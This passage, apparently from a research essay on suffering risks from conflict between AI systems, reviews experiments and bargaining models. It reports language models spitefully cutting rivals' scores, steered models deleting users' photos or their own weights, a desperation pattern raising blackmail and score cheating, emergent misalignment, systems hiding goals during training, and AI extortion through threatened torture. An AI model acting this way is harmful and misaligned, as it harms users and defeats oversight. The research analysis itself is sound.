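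DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once evolution can produce players who stick to a fixed action, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out a best response reduces fitness even slightly more than following a fixed rule, the fixed selfish action wins in a single game. But an agent that plays many different games needs many fixed rules. When each extra rule reduces fitness enough, a single general preference does better, and spite or altruism can evolve again. In one set of simulations, players spent some of their time in a game where they hurt each other a lot and the rest in one where they helped each other a little. Spite evolved even when the hostile game made up only about a tenth of their play.

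The simulations are small, with ten players, two games and 30 rounds, and evolution differs from training a neural network. Still, they suggest that a modest amount of harsh competition could be enough to produce a general disposition to spite, and that cooperative environments could produce the opposite.

Macé and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the pressure, such as scoring agents on their absolute performance or filtering out human feedback that rewards vengeance. They are not confident that this would work on a misaligned system, because it isn't clear how much training environments influence the goals such a system ends up with.

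#### Signs of spite and revenge in language models

In *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), eight language models chose between allocations of points to themselves and a rival model, such as 5 points with 7 for the rival or 4 points with 1 for the rival. Some gave up points to lower the rival's score, while others took the most points for themselves. This is weak evidence of spite, because the prompts described a 100-point evaluation and told the models whether they were ahead or behind, so a model could reasonably have treated winning as its task.

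Revenge is another possible motive. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including the reasoning models o3-mini (from OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1, as onlookers in a game where one player divides 30 points between itself and another. The onlooker has 10 points and can give up as many as 9 to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. It never meets the players again, so it gains nothing from punishing them. The models punished more often than human participants did, and their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14. The number of points they had to give up affected their decisions less than it affected humans' decisions, though the two reasoning models were closer to humans in this respect. The researchers gave the models personas, so some of this behaviour may reflect a model's idea of how an indignant person would act.

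The harm in both experiments was lost points, so they show at most a willingness to make others worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models. Sadism matters most for the strict claim, because a sadist wants suffering itself, whatever its enemy cares about.

#### Revenge and sadism

Revenge could lead to suffering in a way that spite doesn't. Macé and colleagues note that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence, and that some belief systems condemn sinners to eternal torment. An AI system that learned about punishment from humans might therefore learn that wrongdoers should feel pain rather than lose something they value. If its enemy couldn't feel anything, the system might take revenge on the people who built the enemy, or on any sentient minds that worked for the enemy.

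Training could also accidentally teach a system to seek others' pain. If it learned by competing against opponents who showed distress whenever they lost, it might come to seek the distress instead of the victory. No source describes a case of this, but it would be a variant of the failure that Macé and colleagues worry about, where a system learns to pursue a stand-in for the goal that its training rewarded.

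The strict claim is that conflict produces suffering only when some party minds suffering. A sadistic system is a counterexample, and so is one that wants wrongdoers to feel pain. The broad claim still holds, but only because it also counts parties that want suffering. This makes it much less informative if training often produces such systems.

The case that comes closest to refuting the broad claim is a system that inflicts suffering out of something like habit. Macé and colleagues describe agents that learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. Since nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment never happens, and training never corrects it for being too harsh. If a betrayal occurred after deployment, such a system might torment the victim endlessly without valuing the torment or having any belief about whether the victim's allies minded. It would want the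 suffering only in the sense that it chooses actions that produce it, and if "wanting" covers every action a system takes, the broad claim becomes true by definition.

### Combatants that can suffer

An AI system at war might itself be able to suffer. Losing could then hurt it, even if its goals concerned only paperclips. This depends on whether it has conscious experiences and whether having its goals thwarted feels bad to it.

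Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for something like pain in 25 open-weight language models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read sentences about painful situations, such as injury, grief and humiliation, and compared it with the activity for sentences about fear, anger, things going wrong and harmless bodily sensations. The average difference gave them a pattern that distinguished sentences about pain from the others in every model. The pattern responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering.

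They then artificially strengthened the pattern in some of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and gave them buttons to press. The altered models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent normally. They did so even when the button offered them nothing in return. The researchers therefore think the pattern disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it makes them try to escape. If so, it lacks part of what makes pain useful to a threatener, since a target that doesn't try to end its pain won't make concessions to end it. Hurting a rival could also be dangerous, because it might make the rival more destructive.

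Tagliabue and colleagues define pain by its causes and effects, and don't claim that the models suffer. They note that suffering, unlike pain in their sense, plausibly requires conscious experience, and they leave open whether language models have any.

Theories of pain disagree about what a conscious AI system would need in order to feel pain. On one theory, pain is a certain kind of felt quality, so a system could be aware that its goals were thwarted without feeling pain. On another, pain represents damage to the body, which would make it hard for software without a body to be in pain. On a third, pain represents bodily damage as bad for the subject. If that theory were widened to cover other kinds of setback, a conscious paperclip maximiser might be in pain whenever someone melted its paperclips. On others, pain is a command to protect part of one's body. Anyone who argues that thwarted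 goals make an AI system suffer has to accept both that the system is conscious and that setbacks to its goals come with unpleasant feelings. Neither follows from its being intelligent or having goals.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is conscious and feels pain when it loses paperclips, but its feelings have no influence on what it does. It resists having its paperclips melted only because it wants paperclips. A rival can gain leverage by threatening the paperclips, but not by making the loss hurt more. Any pain would therefore be a side effect of a threat to property, not deliberate suffering. It could still be enormous if the system consisted of billions of conscious copies.

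If the pain does influence the system, so that it would give up some paperclips to make it stop, then the system disvalues at least its own suffering. If it also minded what happened to its copies, a rival could capture one and threaten to hurt it. The strict claim would hold, because one party disvalues suffering, though not in the way people usually have in mind, since the system might have no human values and no concern for anyone else. Its makers could fail completely at alignment and still produce a system that rivals could threaten with suffering.

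Such AI systems could try to edit out their capacity to feel pain if it made them vulnerable, a defence that humans mostly lack. But a rival that held a copy of a system might be able to put the capacity back.

### How the claims fare

The table sets out how each case affects the two claims.

| Who minds or wants the suffering? | Strict claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but the threatener thinks its rival minds | Fails | Holds, if the belief at the time of the threat counts |
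| The people a fighting system serves | Holds if they count as parties, fails if only the AI systems do | Holds |
| A bystander with something to give | Fails | Holds |
| Nobody, and a spiteful system attacks what its indifferent rival values | Holds, since the harm is to property | Holds |
| A fighting system that is sadistic or wants wrongdoers to feel pain | Fails | Holds, because it covers anyone who wants suffering |
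| Nobody, but a system punishes by a rule that training never corrected | Fails | Holds only on a very thin meaning of "wants" |
| Nobody, but a fighting system feels pain that doesn't affect its choices | Doesn't apply, since the pain is a side effect | Doesn't apply |
| A fighting system that tries to avoid its own pain | Holds | Holds |

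## Would misaligned AI systems really be indifferent to suffering?

A paperclip maximiser is indifferent to suffering because the people who made up the example gave it only one goal. Real AI systems get their goals from training, and the companies that train them are trying to make helpful assistants. If this training instils some human values even when it goes wrong, conflicts between two wholly indifferent systems may be rare, even if the reasoning about what such systems would threaten each other with is sound.

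### Three ways a goal could turn out

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes three cases. In case A, the AI is trying to do what a human wants it to try to do. In case B, it is trying to do something "weirdly and vaguely related" to what a human wants. In case C, it is trying to do something random. Byrnes doubts that case C is a serious possibility, and would doubt it even if nobody had ever worked on alignment, because everyone who builds an AI will try the obvious techniques for making it do what they want. He thinks those techniques will get from C to B, but not from B to A.

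Byrnes compares building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye, a future of peace and prosperity, scores very high. Some other parts of the board have very negative scores, because an AI that wants something close to what its programmers intended might want something terrible. A dart that misses the board scores zero. Byrnes reasons that an AI with a random goal would almost certainly create no suffering minds, because they are a very specific arrangement of matter, unless the AI could suffer itself. Goals closer to human ones are more dangerous because people will try to give AI systems a humanlike notion of suffering, and a system that has the notion can have goals about it. Byrnes thinks it will be easy to hit the board, so he favours improving the aim. However, a miss could score below zero, because an indifferent system might still cause suffering as a by-product or threaten people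 with it.

Michael St. Jules, whose question about alignment work prompted the comparison, thinks an AI can hold more or fewer human values along a continuum, and objects that the description of case B fits every point strictly between A and C. He is therefore less sure than Byrnes that AI systems will rarely land between B and C. A system there might give suffering a little weight, or give it weight only in some situations. St. Jules also doubts that moving from B towards A makes astronomical suffering less likely, which bears on the value of alignment work as a whole.

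Case B even includes goals that leave out suffering. Suppose a company trains an AI on its users' approval. The AI might come to want approving messages, which it could write itself, or smiling faces, which it could build out of molecules without creating any conscious beings. It might instead want its users not to suffer and care nothing for anyone else. Each of these goals is recognisably connected to what the company wanted, but a rival could use a threat of torture against the AI only if it had the last goal and the victims were its users.

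AI systems might end up with arbitrary goals because developers reward behaviour and can't directly set what a system wants. A system that understood its situation and wanted something else could behave well to get through training, which would then do little to shape its real goal. Byrnes's doubts about case C apply mainly to the sort of AI architecture he works on. But if training can produce deceptive systems, he accepts that their goals might be as random as wanting one's field of view to be all white, even after reasonable efforts to prevent this.

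Bostrom gave a different reason in 2014, arguing that a programmer in a hurry would choose a simple, meaningless goal because it is easier to write down and easier for a machine to learn. This argument doesn't fit language models well, because nobody writes a goal into them. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text, and then from further training that often relies on people's judgements of their answers. When such systems fail, they typically pursue a stand-in for what their training rewarded, and most of what it rewarded has something to do with people. This is a reason to expect case B more often than case C, but a weaker reason to expect concern for suffering, since the stand-in could be approval or a high score.

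### What language models will pay to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) measured how much language models will give up to avoid killing. Nine models each drove a crew of two tractors on a simulated farm to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the autopilot stopped and the model could drive over the animal with no fuel penalty, swerve (which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of 208), or leave the pasture (which used much more). Hitting a rock lost 10 units, and no model hit more than about 1% of the rocks, so the models understood the fuel penalties.

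Some runs used a briefing that listed morality, without defining it, among three things that counted towards the crew's score, and others used a briefing that left morality out. Both briefings told the model to act as though the shift were real. For each of eight models, the table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality in the briefing | No mention of morality |
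|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The first six are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When the briefing didn't mention morality, they behaved much as an indifferent system would, although sparing an animal used only about 1% of a tank that never ran out. When it did, five of the six spared nearly every animal. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned under the morality briefing that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would avoid hurting it. Under the other briefing, it treated the pig as an obstacle it could flatten without losing anything.

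The models' concern for the animals also depended on details of the setup. When the experimenters switched off Haiku's reasoning, it hit 94% of the animals even when its briefing mentioned morality. The morality briefing also contained four lines of driving instructions that never mentioned animals. Removing those lines reduced the share of animals hit from 39% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 18% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, the ninth model.

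Brazilek and colleagues leave open whether the models spared animals to raise their score or because the word "morality" reminded them that consequences matter. Some results support the first explanation. Two models that learned that the animals counted towards the score drove over fewer than 1% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol flattened nearly all the hay bales without the morality briefing, but with it spared nearly all the bales as well as the animals. Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, which suggests that the models were partly trying to protect the farmer's property.

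None of this looks like a wish to cause harm. Some models drove over animals even when swerving carried no penalty, but the messages they sent while doing so were mostly nonchalant. The animals were imaginary, and the test counted deaths, which need not involve much suffering. The experiment is most informative about assistants that take their priorities from a briefing. Nobody would put morality in the briefing of a system that had escaped human control, so its behaviour might be closer to the right-hand column, unless it had made concern for others a goal of its own.

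### Preferences that do not become motives

Language models also rank outcomes quite consistently when researchers ask them to choose, and they often rank saving lives highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect what models do. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people of one nationality or another, and fitted a ranking for each model that predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing.

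The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work.

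When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the model's work over work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject.

Reluctance to take part in harm is different from a desire to prevent it, and the difference matters for extortion. An extortioner who threatens to torture people needs a target that will give in to stop someone else from torturing them. A system that only refuses to torture people itself can refuse the extortioner too. The models in this experiment showed some signs of reluctance to do harm but no signs of a desire to prevent it. However, the people they might have helped were mentioned only in a sentence about an imaginary sponsor, and the models could help them only indirectly, by writing a better essay. A model might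 respond more strongly to a direct choice.

The study follows up *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which gave 23 models many choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. It fitted a score to each outcome, with some random variation, so that the gap between two scores predicted how often a model would choose one outcome over the other. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Larger models also ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another. If that holds for attitudes to suffering, rival AI systems trained on much the same data could mostly care about suffering or mostly not.

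The results closest to suffering concern lives and wellbeing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These weights are uneven but positive, so a system that acted on them would count harm to people as a loss. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models increasingly rejected coercive power. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome they scored highest more than 60% of the time. However, these are all stated choices, and the essays suggest that such choices may have little effect on behaviour elsewhere.

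The weights are not very stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, framed as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across these contexts, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Choices about harm were among the most sensitive to context. GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio may therefore describe its answers to one kind of question better than any settled attitude to human life.

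### Recognising pain and avoiding it

A system can't object to suffering unless it can represent it, and language models appear able to. Tagliabue and colleagues found an internal pattern for pain that responds to harm aimed at the model, but the patterns they extracted for fear and negative emotion responded more strongly when the user was suffering. In conversations where a user was hurt, grieving or in crisis, these two patterns averaged 0.38 and 0.29 standard deviations above the model's mean, compared with 0.16 and 0.23 in conversations that were hostile or unpleasant to the model. The researchers think the models recognise that the user is distressed, which might make behaviour resembling empathy possible. The same ability would also be useful to a system that wanted to cause suffering.

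*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who extracted patterns for 171 emotions from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the model reused the same patterns for its own character, the user and people in stories. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model resort to blackmail more often and more likely to cheat to get a high score. Williams argues that such experiments don't yet separate states that work like pleasure and pain from related things such as preferences, value judgements and role-play.

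Whether the models feel distress at suffering or only judge it to be bad matters a great deal for whether they have welfare, but less for whether a rival could extort them. A system that gave up resources to prevent suffering would be equally easy to threaten in either case.

Several experiments have tested whether models will give something up to avoid pain of their own. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), Google's small model Gemma 2 9B played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. It consistently chose 3 when the choice had no side effect, but almost never chose 3 when the prompt said that doing so would cause it pain, whether the prompt gave the intensity as a number or in words.

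The game comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models with 50 runs at each level of pain. On a pain scale from 1 to 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ took the extra point while the pain was slight and gave it up once the pain passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however slight it was. Some answers were hard to explain as aversion to pain. For example, Command R+ went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating".

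Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, suspected that models might be reacting to the word "pain", so they kept the game but replaced the pain with consequences an AI system might plausibly care about, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power. One version offered free time as a reward. They tested eight models in six scenarios each. The models showed no detectable trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations, and a coherent one in only four or five (the paper gives both 8.3% and 10.4%). So in this game, most of the models had no steady preference that a rival could have exploited by threatening to delete them.

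In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models could press a button that would relieve their pain or one that did nothing. In some versions, the relief button would also delete the user's files, or the user's poems and photos of their children. The paper's main finding is that language models do not report pain states that experimenters inject, which is another reason to be cautious about treating internal patterns as evidence that a model is in pain.

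These experiments provide little evidence about concern for others, since a system might give up points to avoid its own pain but none to spare anyone else. The stakes were also tiny. In the number game, avoiding the pain meant giving up one point, and the pain was only a sentence in a prompt.

### Training that makes models malicious

Some training appears to make a model malicious rather than indifferent. In *emergent misalignment*, further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and others drew attention to it in 2025 with models that were trained to write insecure code without warning the user and then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

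Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could predict how aligned a model's answer would be after the narrow training from its internal activity before that training, when it had read only the question, which suggests that some of the unevenness was already present. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall.

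The effect counts against the paperclip maximiser as a model of how language models go wrong. Human text contains many villains and helpful people, and a model trained on it may be able to act like either. Training that damages its helpfulness could leave it acting like a villain, and many villains want others to suffer. However, a chatbot gives up nothing by answering maliciously, so these results don't show that a model would use energy or give up territory to hurt anyone. The results also come from models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad behaviour.

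Tagliabue and colleagues found something closer to a real preference for harm. In one version of their button test, they strengthened the pain pattern in Qwen 2.5 and made it choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one. The mid-sized model chose the harmful one 94% of the time, while an indifferent system would have chosen it about half the time. Random patterns of the same strength produced far fewer harmful choices, so the reversal was not just a result of disturbing the model. Ordinary training had not produced this state, but the result shows that a model that almost never chooses harm can come to prefer it after a change to one internal pattern.

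### How much concern is enough to matter

On this evidence, a misaligned system built by present methods would probably have some concern for suffering, unlike a paperclip maximiser. That concern would likely be strong in situations like those in its training and weak or absent elsewhere. It might also have turned into malice. A system could still end up with arbitrary goals, especially if it learns to hide them during training.

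Present-day models are an unreliable guide to systems that could fight over planets. Such systems would be far more capable and might have had time to work out their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences and were more opposed to having them changed. If that trend continues, models' inconsistent concern for suffering could become more stable as systems improve, either at a high level or at almost nothing.

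Such concern might be too weak to attract threats. In the energy example, system A would threaten suffering rather than system B's property only if B would give up more than 30 of the 100 units to prevent it. The farm experiment didn't test sacrifices that large. Sparing an animal took at most 8 units of fuel, less than 4% of a tank, and when it took that much, Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 39% of the animals even with morality in the briefing. If a misaligned system's concern faded as quickly when the sacrifice grew, A would do better to threaten the factories.

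But the farm put one animal at risk at a time, and a threatener can add victims. Suppose B would give up 2 units to prevent the torture of a thousand digital minds. If B's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, A needs to threaten just over 15,000 of them to do better than by threatening the property. If each tenfold increase in victims raises what B would give up by only 2 units, A needs more than 10¹⁷ of them. Creating that many minds might take far more resources than A could hope to gain.

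How a system's concern grows with the number of victims may therefore matter more than how strongly it cares about one. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices about quantities of lives and other goods often fit a slower-growing curve very well, with each tenfold increase adding the same amount. This is mildly reassuring, but the curve came from stated choices, and nobody knows whether it would hold for numbers far larger than those tested. A system that reasoned its way to treating every victim equally would be much easier to threaten, even if it cared very little about each one.

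The threatener may also be able to influence how much the target cares. If B would give up 15 units to prevent an act of torture when it considers it in one context, a shift of the size that Trhlik and colleagues measured would raise that to about 37 in another, enough to make suffering the better threat. A rival that understood B would describe its threat in whatever terms moved B most, for example as a test of whether B was a moral agent. A system whose concern was weak in most contexts and strong in a few could be nearly as vulnerable to such threats as one that cared strongly all the time.

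## Does caring about suffering make an AI system a target for extortion?

A misaligned system built by present methods may care too little about suffering for anyone to extort it by threatening to cause suffering. If alignment researchers achieve their aims, an AI system will care about suffering strongly, in every context, and perhaps in proportion to the number of victims. Each of these qualities would make such threats more effective.

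### The worst outcome as the best threat

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes how an AI built to pursue humanity's values could become a target for extortion. He defines a *hyperexistential risk* as the risk of a fate worse than death, which covers any powerful AI whose effects are worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He imagines that engineers have written down humanity's true values as a function, V, that scores every possible future. They have also built an AI that tries to make V as high as possible, but they aren't certain that it is immune to extortion. The most effective threat against this AI is then to bring about the future with the lowest V, and Yudkowsky concludes that this could make the worst futures more likely.

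The engineers in this example have got almost everything right, and their AI is dangerous because its values are correct. A paperclip maximiser's worst outcome is a universe without paperclips, which nobody else has reason to dread. But when an AI shares humanity's values, whatever a rival does to horrify the AI will also horrify people.

Yudkowsky's phrase about the lowest point of V needs some qualification, because bringing about the worst possible future would presumably take most of the matter and energy in the universe, and a rival that controlled that much would have nobody left to extort. By Nash's formula, a rival should instead threaten the act whose harm, as V measures it, most exceeds the rival's own loss from carrying it out.

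An AI can be extorted even if it doesn't contain an explicit copy of V, as Yudkowsky's does. The rival only has to know roughly what its target would make concessions to prevent. People have written about torture for thousands of years, so a rival that had learned from human text would not need to see the AI's code to know this.

The target of extortion must also have something to hand over. Humans who had lost control of the world would not, but an aligned AI that controlled half of the world's energy would have plenty. Its existence could therefore give a rival that is indifferent to suffering a reason to create it.

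### One system that cares and one that doesn't

In the energy example, each system has 40 units to fall back on and can spend 5 of them either to destroy property worth 30 to the other or to create suffering. Two systems that are indifferent to suffering both threaten property and split the 100 units evenly.

Suppose that A is still indifferent to suffering, but B would give up 80 units to prevent the suffering that A can create with 5. A's threat of suffering scores 80 − 5 = 75, compared with 25 for its threat to property, so A threatens suffering. B gains nothing by threatening suffering in return, because A wouldn't mind it and B would. B's best threat is still to destroy A's property.

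If talks fail and both carry out their threats, A has 40 − 5 − 30 = 5 units. B still has 35 units of energy, but it counts the suffering as a loss of 80, so the outcome is worth −45 to it. By Nash's formula, A's share of the 100 units is

½ × 100 + ½ × (5 − (−45)) = 75,

and B receives 25. B's compassion has cost it half of what it would have had. Each further unit that B would give up to prevent the suffering moves another half unit to A. At 130, A gets all 100 units, and beyond that A could demand things that B owned before the dispute began.

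If the bargaining goes as Nash assumed, A and B agree on 75 to 25, and A never creates the suffering. B loses 25 units that it could have spent on good lives, and A spends them on something that B thinks worthless. Anyone who cares about the future as a whole should regard that as a serious loss, but it isn't an s-risk unless A's use of the energy causes suffering.

Suffering occurs if talks fail, because A has bound itself to create it. If neither system cared about suffering, the same failure would have wrecked factories instead. B's compassion may also make failure more likely, because A has to guess how much B would give up to prevent the suffering and will sometimes demand too much. The loss of property is easier to value, since A can estimate how long B would take to rebuild a power station.

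#### When both sides care

Threatening to create suffering would not work if A cared about suffering as much as B did. A would lose 85 by creating it (the 5 units of energy and the 80 that A would have given up to prevent the suffering), while B would lose 80. The threat would score −5, the same as between two indifferent systems.

The table shows how the split changes with what each system would give up to prevent the suffering that the other could create.

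| A would give up | B would give up | A's best threat | Split between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Property | 50–50 |
| 0 | 80 | Suffering | 75–25 |
| 40 | 80 | Suffering | 55–45 |
| 80 | 80 | Property | 50–50 |

With these numbers, A prefers to threaten suffering only if B's concern exceeds A's by more than 30 units. The system most vulnerable to such threats is therefore a compassionate one with a powerful rival that cares much less. If every powerful system cared equally about everyone's suffering, threatening suffering would give them no more leverage than if none of them cared at all.

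The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, considers more broadly whether good values are a handicap in competition. Under the optimistic *strategy-stealing assumption*, a good agent can copy whatever works for a ruthless one, so values don't affect who wins. Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. The most competitive strategy might involve a lot of suffering, which a good agent would directly disvalue and its competitor wouldn't. Good values might also have "unique vulnerabilities", such as a need to protect frail biological humans.

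Carlsmith's examples are not about extortion, but B is at a disadvantage in two ways in the energy example. If B copied A's strategy and committed itself to creating suffering, the threat would frighten only B. B is also vulnerable to A's threat because it has people, or minds like theirs, to protect.

### Ten units against ninety

So far A and B have been equally powerful. Threats of suffering could be even more useful to a rival weaker than B, because the rival can harm B without getting past B's defences.

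Suppose B holds 90 units, A holds only 10, and A cannot damage B's property. If B were indifferent to suffering, it could ignore A. But suppose B cares about suffering, and by B's values the suffering A can create with one unit cancels the good B can do with 9. A could then cancel all the good B can do with its 90 units by spending its own 10.

Each system would then have nothing by its own standards. There are still 100 units to share if they agree, so Nash's formula gives them 50 each. A has gone from a tenth of the resources to half, even though it can't damage anything B owns.

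The result depends on *k*, the number of units of good that A cancels with each unit it spends on suffering. If A threatens to spend all 10 of its units this way, its share comes to 5*k* + 5, which is 50 when *k* is 9 and all 100 when *k* is 19. When *k* is 1, a unit spent on suffering does only as much bad as a unit spent well does good. Carrying out the threat would then lose A as much as B, so the threat is useless and A's share stays at the 10 it began with. The argument about weak rivals therefore assumes that bad things either matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to make.

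Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, published *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) as part of its *Better Futures* essay series. The essay gives several reasons to think this assumption might be true. Some moral views give more weight to suffering than to happiness. On others, there is a limit to how good the future can be but no comparable limit to how bad it can be, and the good doesn't offset the bad. Some bad things may also take far fewer resources to make than any good that could make up for them.

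Everyday life seems to support the last of these. A torturer can ruin someone's life in an afternoon with household tools, but nobody can make a life wonderful with so little time and equipment. This may be true only of animals, though, which evolved to respond more urgently to injury than to pleasure. An engineer who could design digital minds might be able to make ecstatic ones with the same resources as tormented ones. *k* would then be close to 1 for anyone who gave happiness and suffering equal weight, and large only for those who thought suffering mattered more.

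A system might also be easy to extort because extra resources are of little use to it. If B could achieve nearly everything it wanted with 20 of its 90 units, it would give up many of the other 70 to prevent even a moderate amount of suffering, but it would lose very little of what it values by doing so.

#### What threats could do to the value of the future

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is mainly about whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future by trading with each other, but it argues that threats could undo much of the benefit. In its example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them to extract resources from him for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

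Forethought argues in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that if bad things do weigh more heavily, groups that spent even a small fraction of all resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. In the figures above, a tenth of the resources cancels the other nine-tenths when *k* is 9, whereas it takes half of them when *k* is 1. A summary of the essay adds that executed threats could bring about outcomes that many groups specifically don't want.

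The essay also considers what happens if every target pays. People with the right moral view might be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. That would be a bad outcome even though nobody carried out a threat.

Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to an effective law against threats. In the example with 10 and 90 units, A would lose 40 units by accepting such a law. A would want compensation, but giving A 40 units to stop it from threatening torture is hard to tell apart from extortion. B might be able to impose the law by force instead.

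Forethought offers all of this tentatively. Its researchers say that they haven't looked into threats in much depth and that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because people worry that spreading knowledge of threats will encourage them. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* explains that the series leaves out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are unlikely or unimportant. The essay is therefore better evidence that threats could matter a great deal than that they probably will.

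#### What a weak rival would need

The formula ignores the possibility that B, which is nine times stronger, might destroy A before A could act. To make its threat work, A would have to act before B could disarm it, or from somewhere B couldn't reach, such as a hidden data centre or a distant star system.

A would also have to convince B that it would spend everything it has on a threat that had already failed, which would leave a paperclip maximiser, for example, unable to make any more paperclips. A threat to spend less is easier to believe. If A bound itself to spend only 2 of its 10 units, it would have 8 left after carrying out the threat, and B would value its own position at 72. The formula would then give A 18 units, which is far less than half of the total but almost double what A started with.

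### Any evil that is cheap to make

A paperclip maximiser in B's position would have nothing to fear from A, which can neither damage its property nor manufacture negative paperclips.

A system that hated staples would be just as vulnerable to extortion as a compassionate one. If each unit's worth of staples cancelled 9 units of whatever else it valued, A could again demand half of everything. An AI that regarded false statements as terrible in themselves would be vulnerable to anyone who could print them in bulk. Aversions to things that nobody can produce in bulk are much safer. An AI that hated the demolition of medieval cathedrals could lose no more than the cathedrals that exist.

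Humans are averse to suffering, but also to death, humiliation and the destruction of wild places. A rival extorting an AI with human values would threaten whichever of these gave it the most leverage for the resources it spent. An AI that shared all human values except the concern for suffering could still face extortion, and might lose a great deal. But if bargaining with it broke down, the rival would carry out some threat other than torturing people.

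### Refusing to pay

The most common reply to this argument is that rivals have no reason to threaten a system if they know it will never give in, however much it cares about suffering.

To see how firm the refusal has to be, suppose A and B have already settled on 50 units each. A now demands another 25 and binds itself to spend 5 units creating suffering if B refuses. If the chance that B concedes is *p*, A gains on average

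25*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 5,

which is positive when *p* is greater than one in six. B is therefore safe only if A is more than five-sixths sure that B will refuse.

The threshold depends on how much the threatener could gain compared with what it could lose. In Baumann's example, where Alice demands $1,000, the threshold is one in three, and it rises to about 71% if Bob is certain to retaliate.

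A's threshold would also be higher if the threat put the original deal at risk. If B responded to the threat by ending the deal, and A carried the threat out, A would have 35 units instead of 50, so it would need more than a 37.5% chance that B would concede. If B also destroyed A's property, A would have only 5 units and would need a chance of more than about 64%. Systems that profit a lot from dealing with each other therefore have some protection against threats.

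#### Choosing a policy instead of an act

B may find it hard to refuse when the threat comes. If A has bound itself to carry it out, B loses 25 units by conceding and 80 by refusing. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best consequences from now on. Baumann notes that an agent that follows it will give in to a threat that is credible enough. A can predict this, so it makes the threat.

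*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, leads to a different choice. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a procedure and considers what would happen if that procedure gave each possible answer everywhere it runs. Suppose A simulates B before deciding whether to threaten it. B's procedure then runs twice, once in A's simulation and once in reality. If it outputs "refuse", A sees this and makes no threat, and B keeps its 50 units. If it outputs "concede", A makes the threat and B ends up with 25. B does better with a policy of refusing, and it keeps that policy even when it faces an actual threat.

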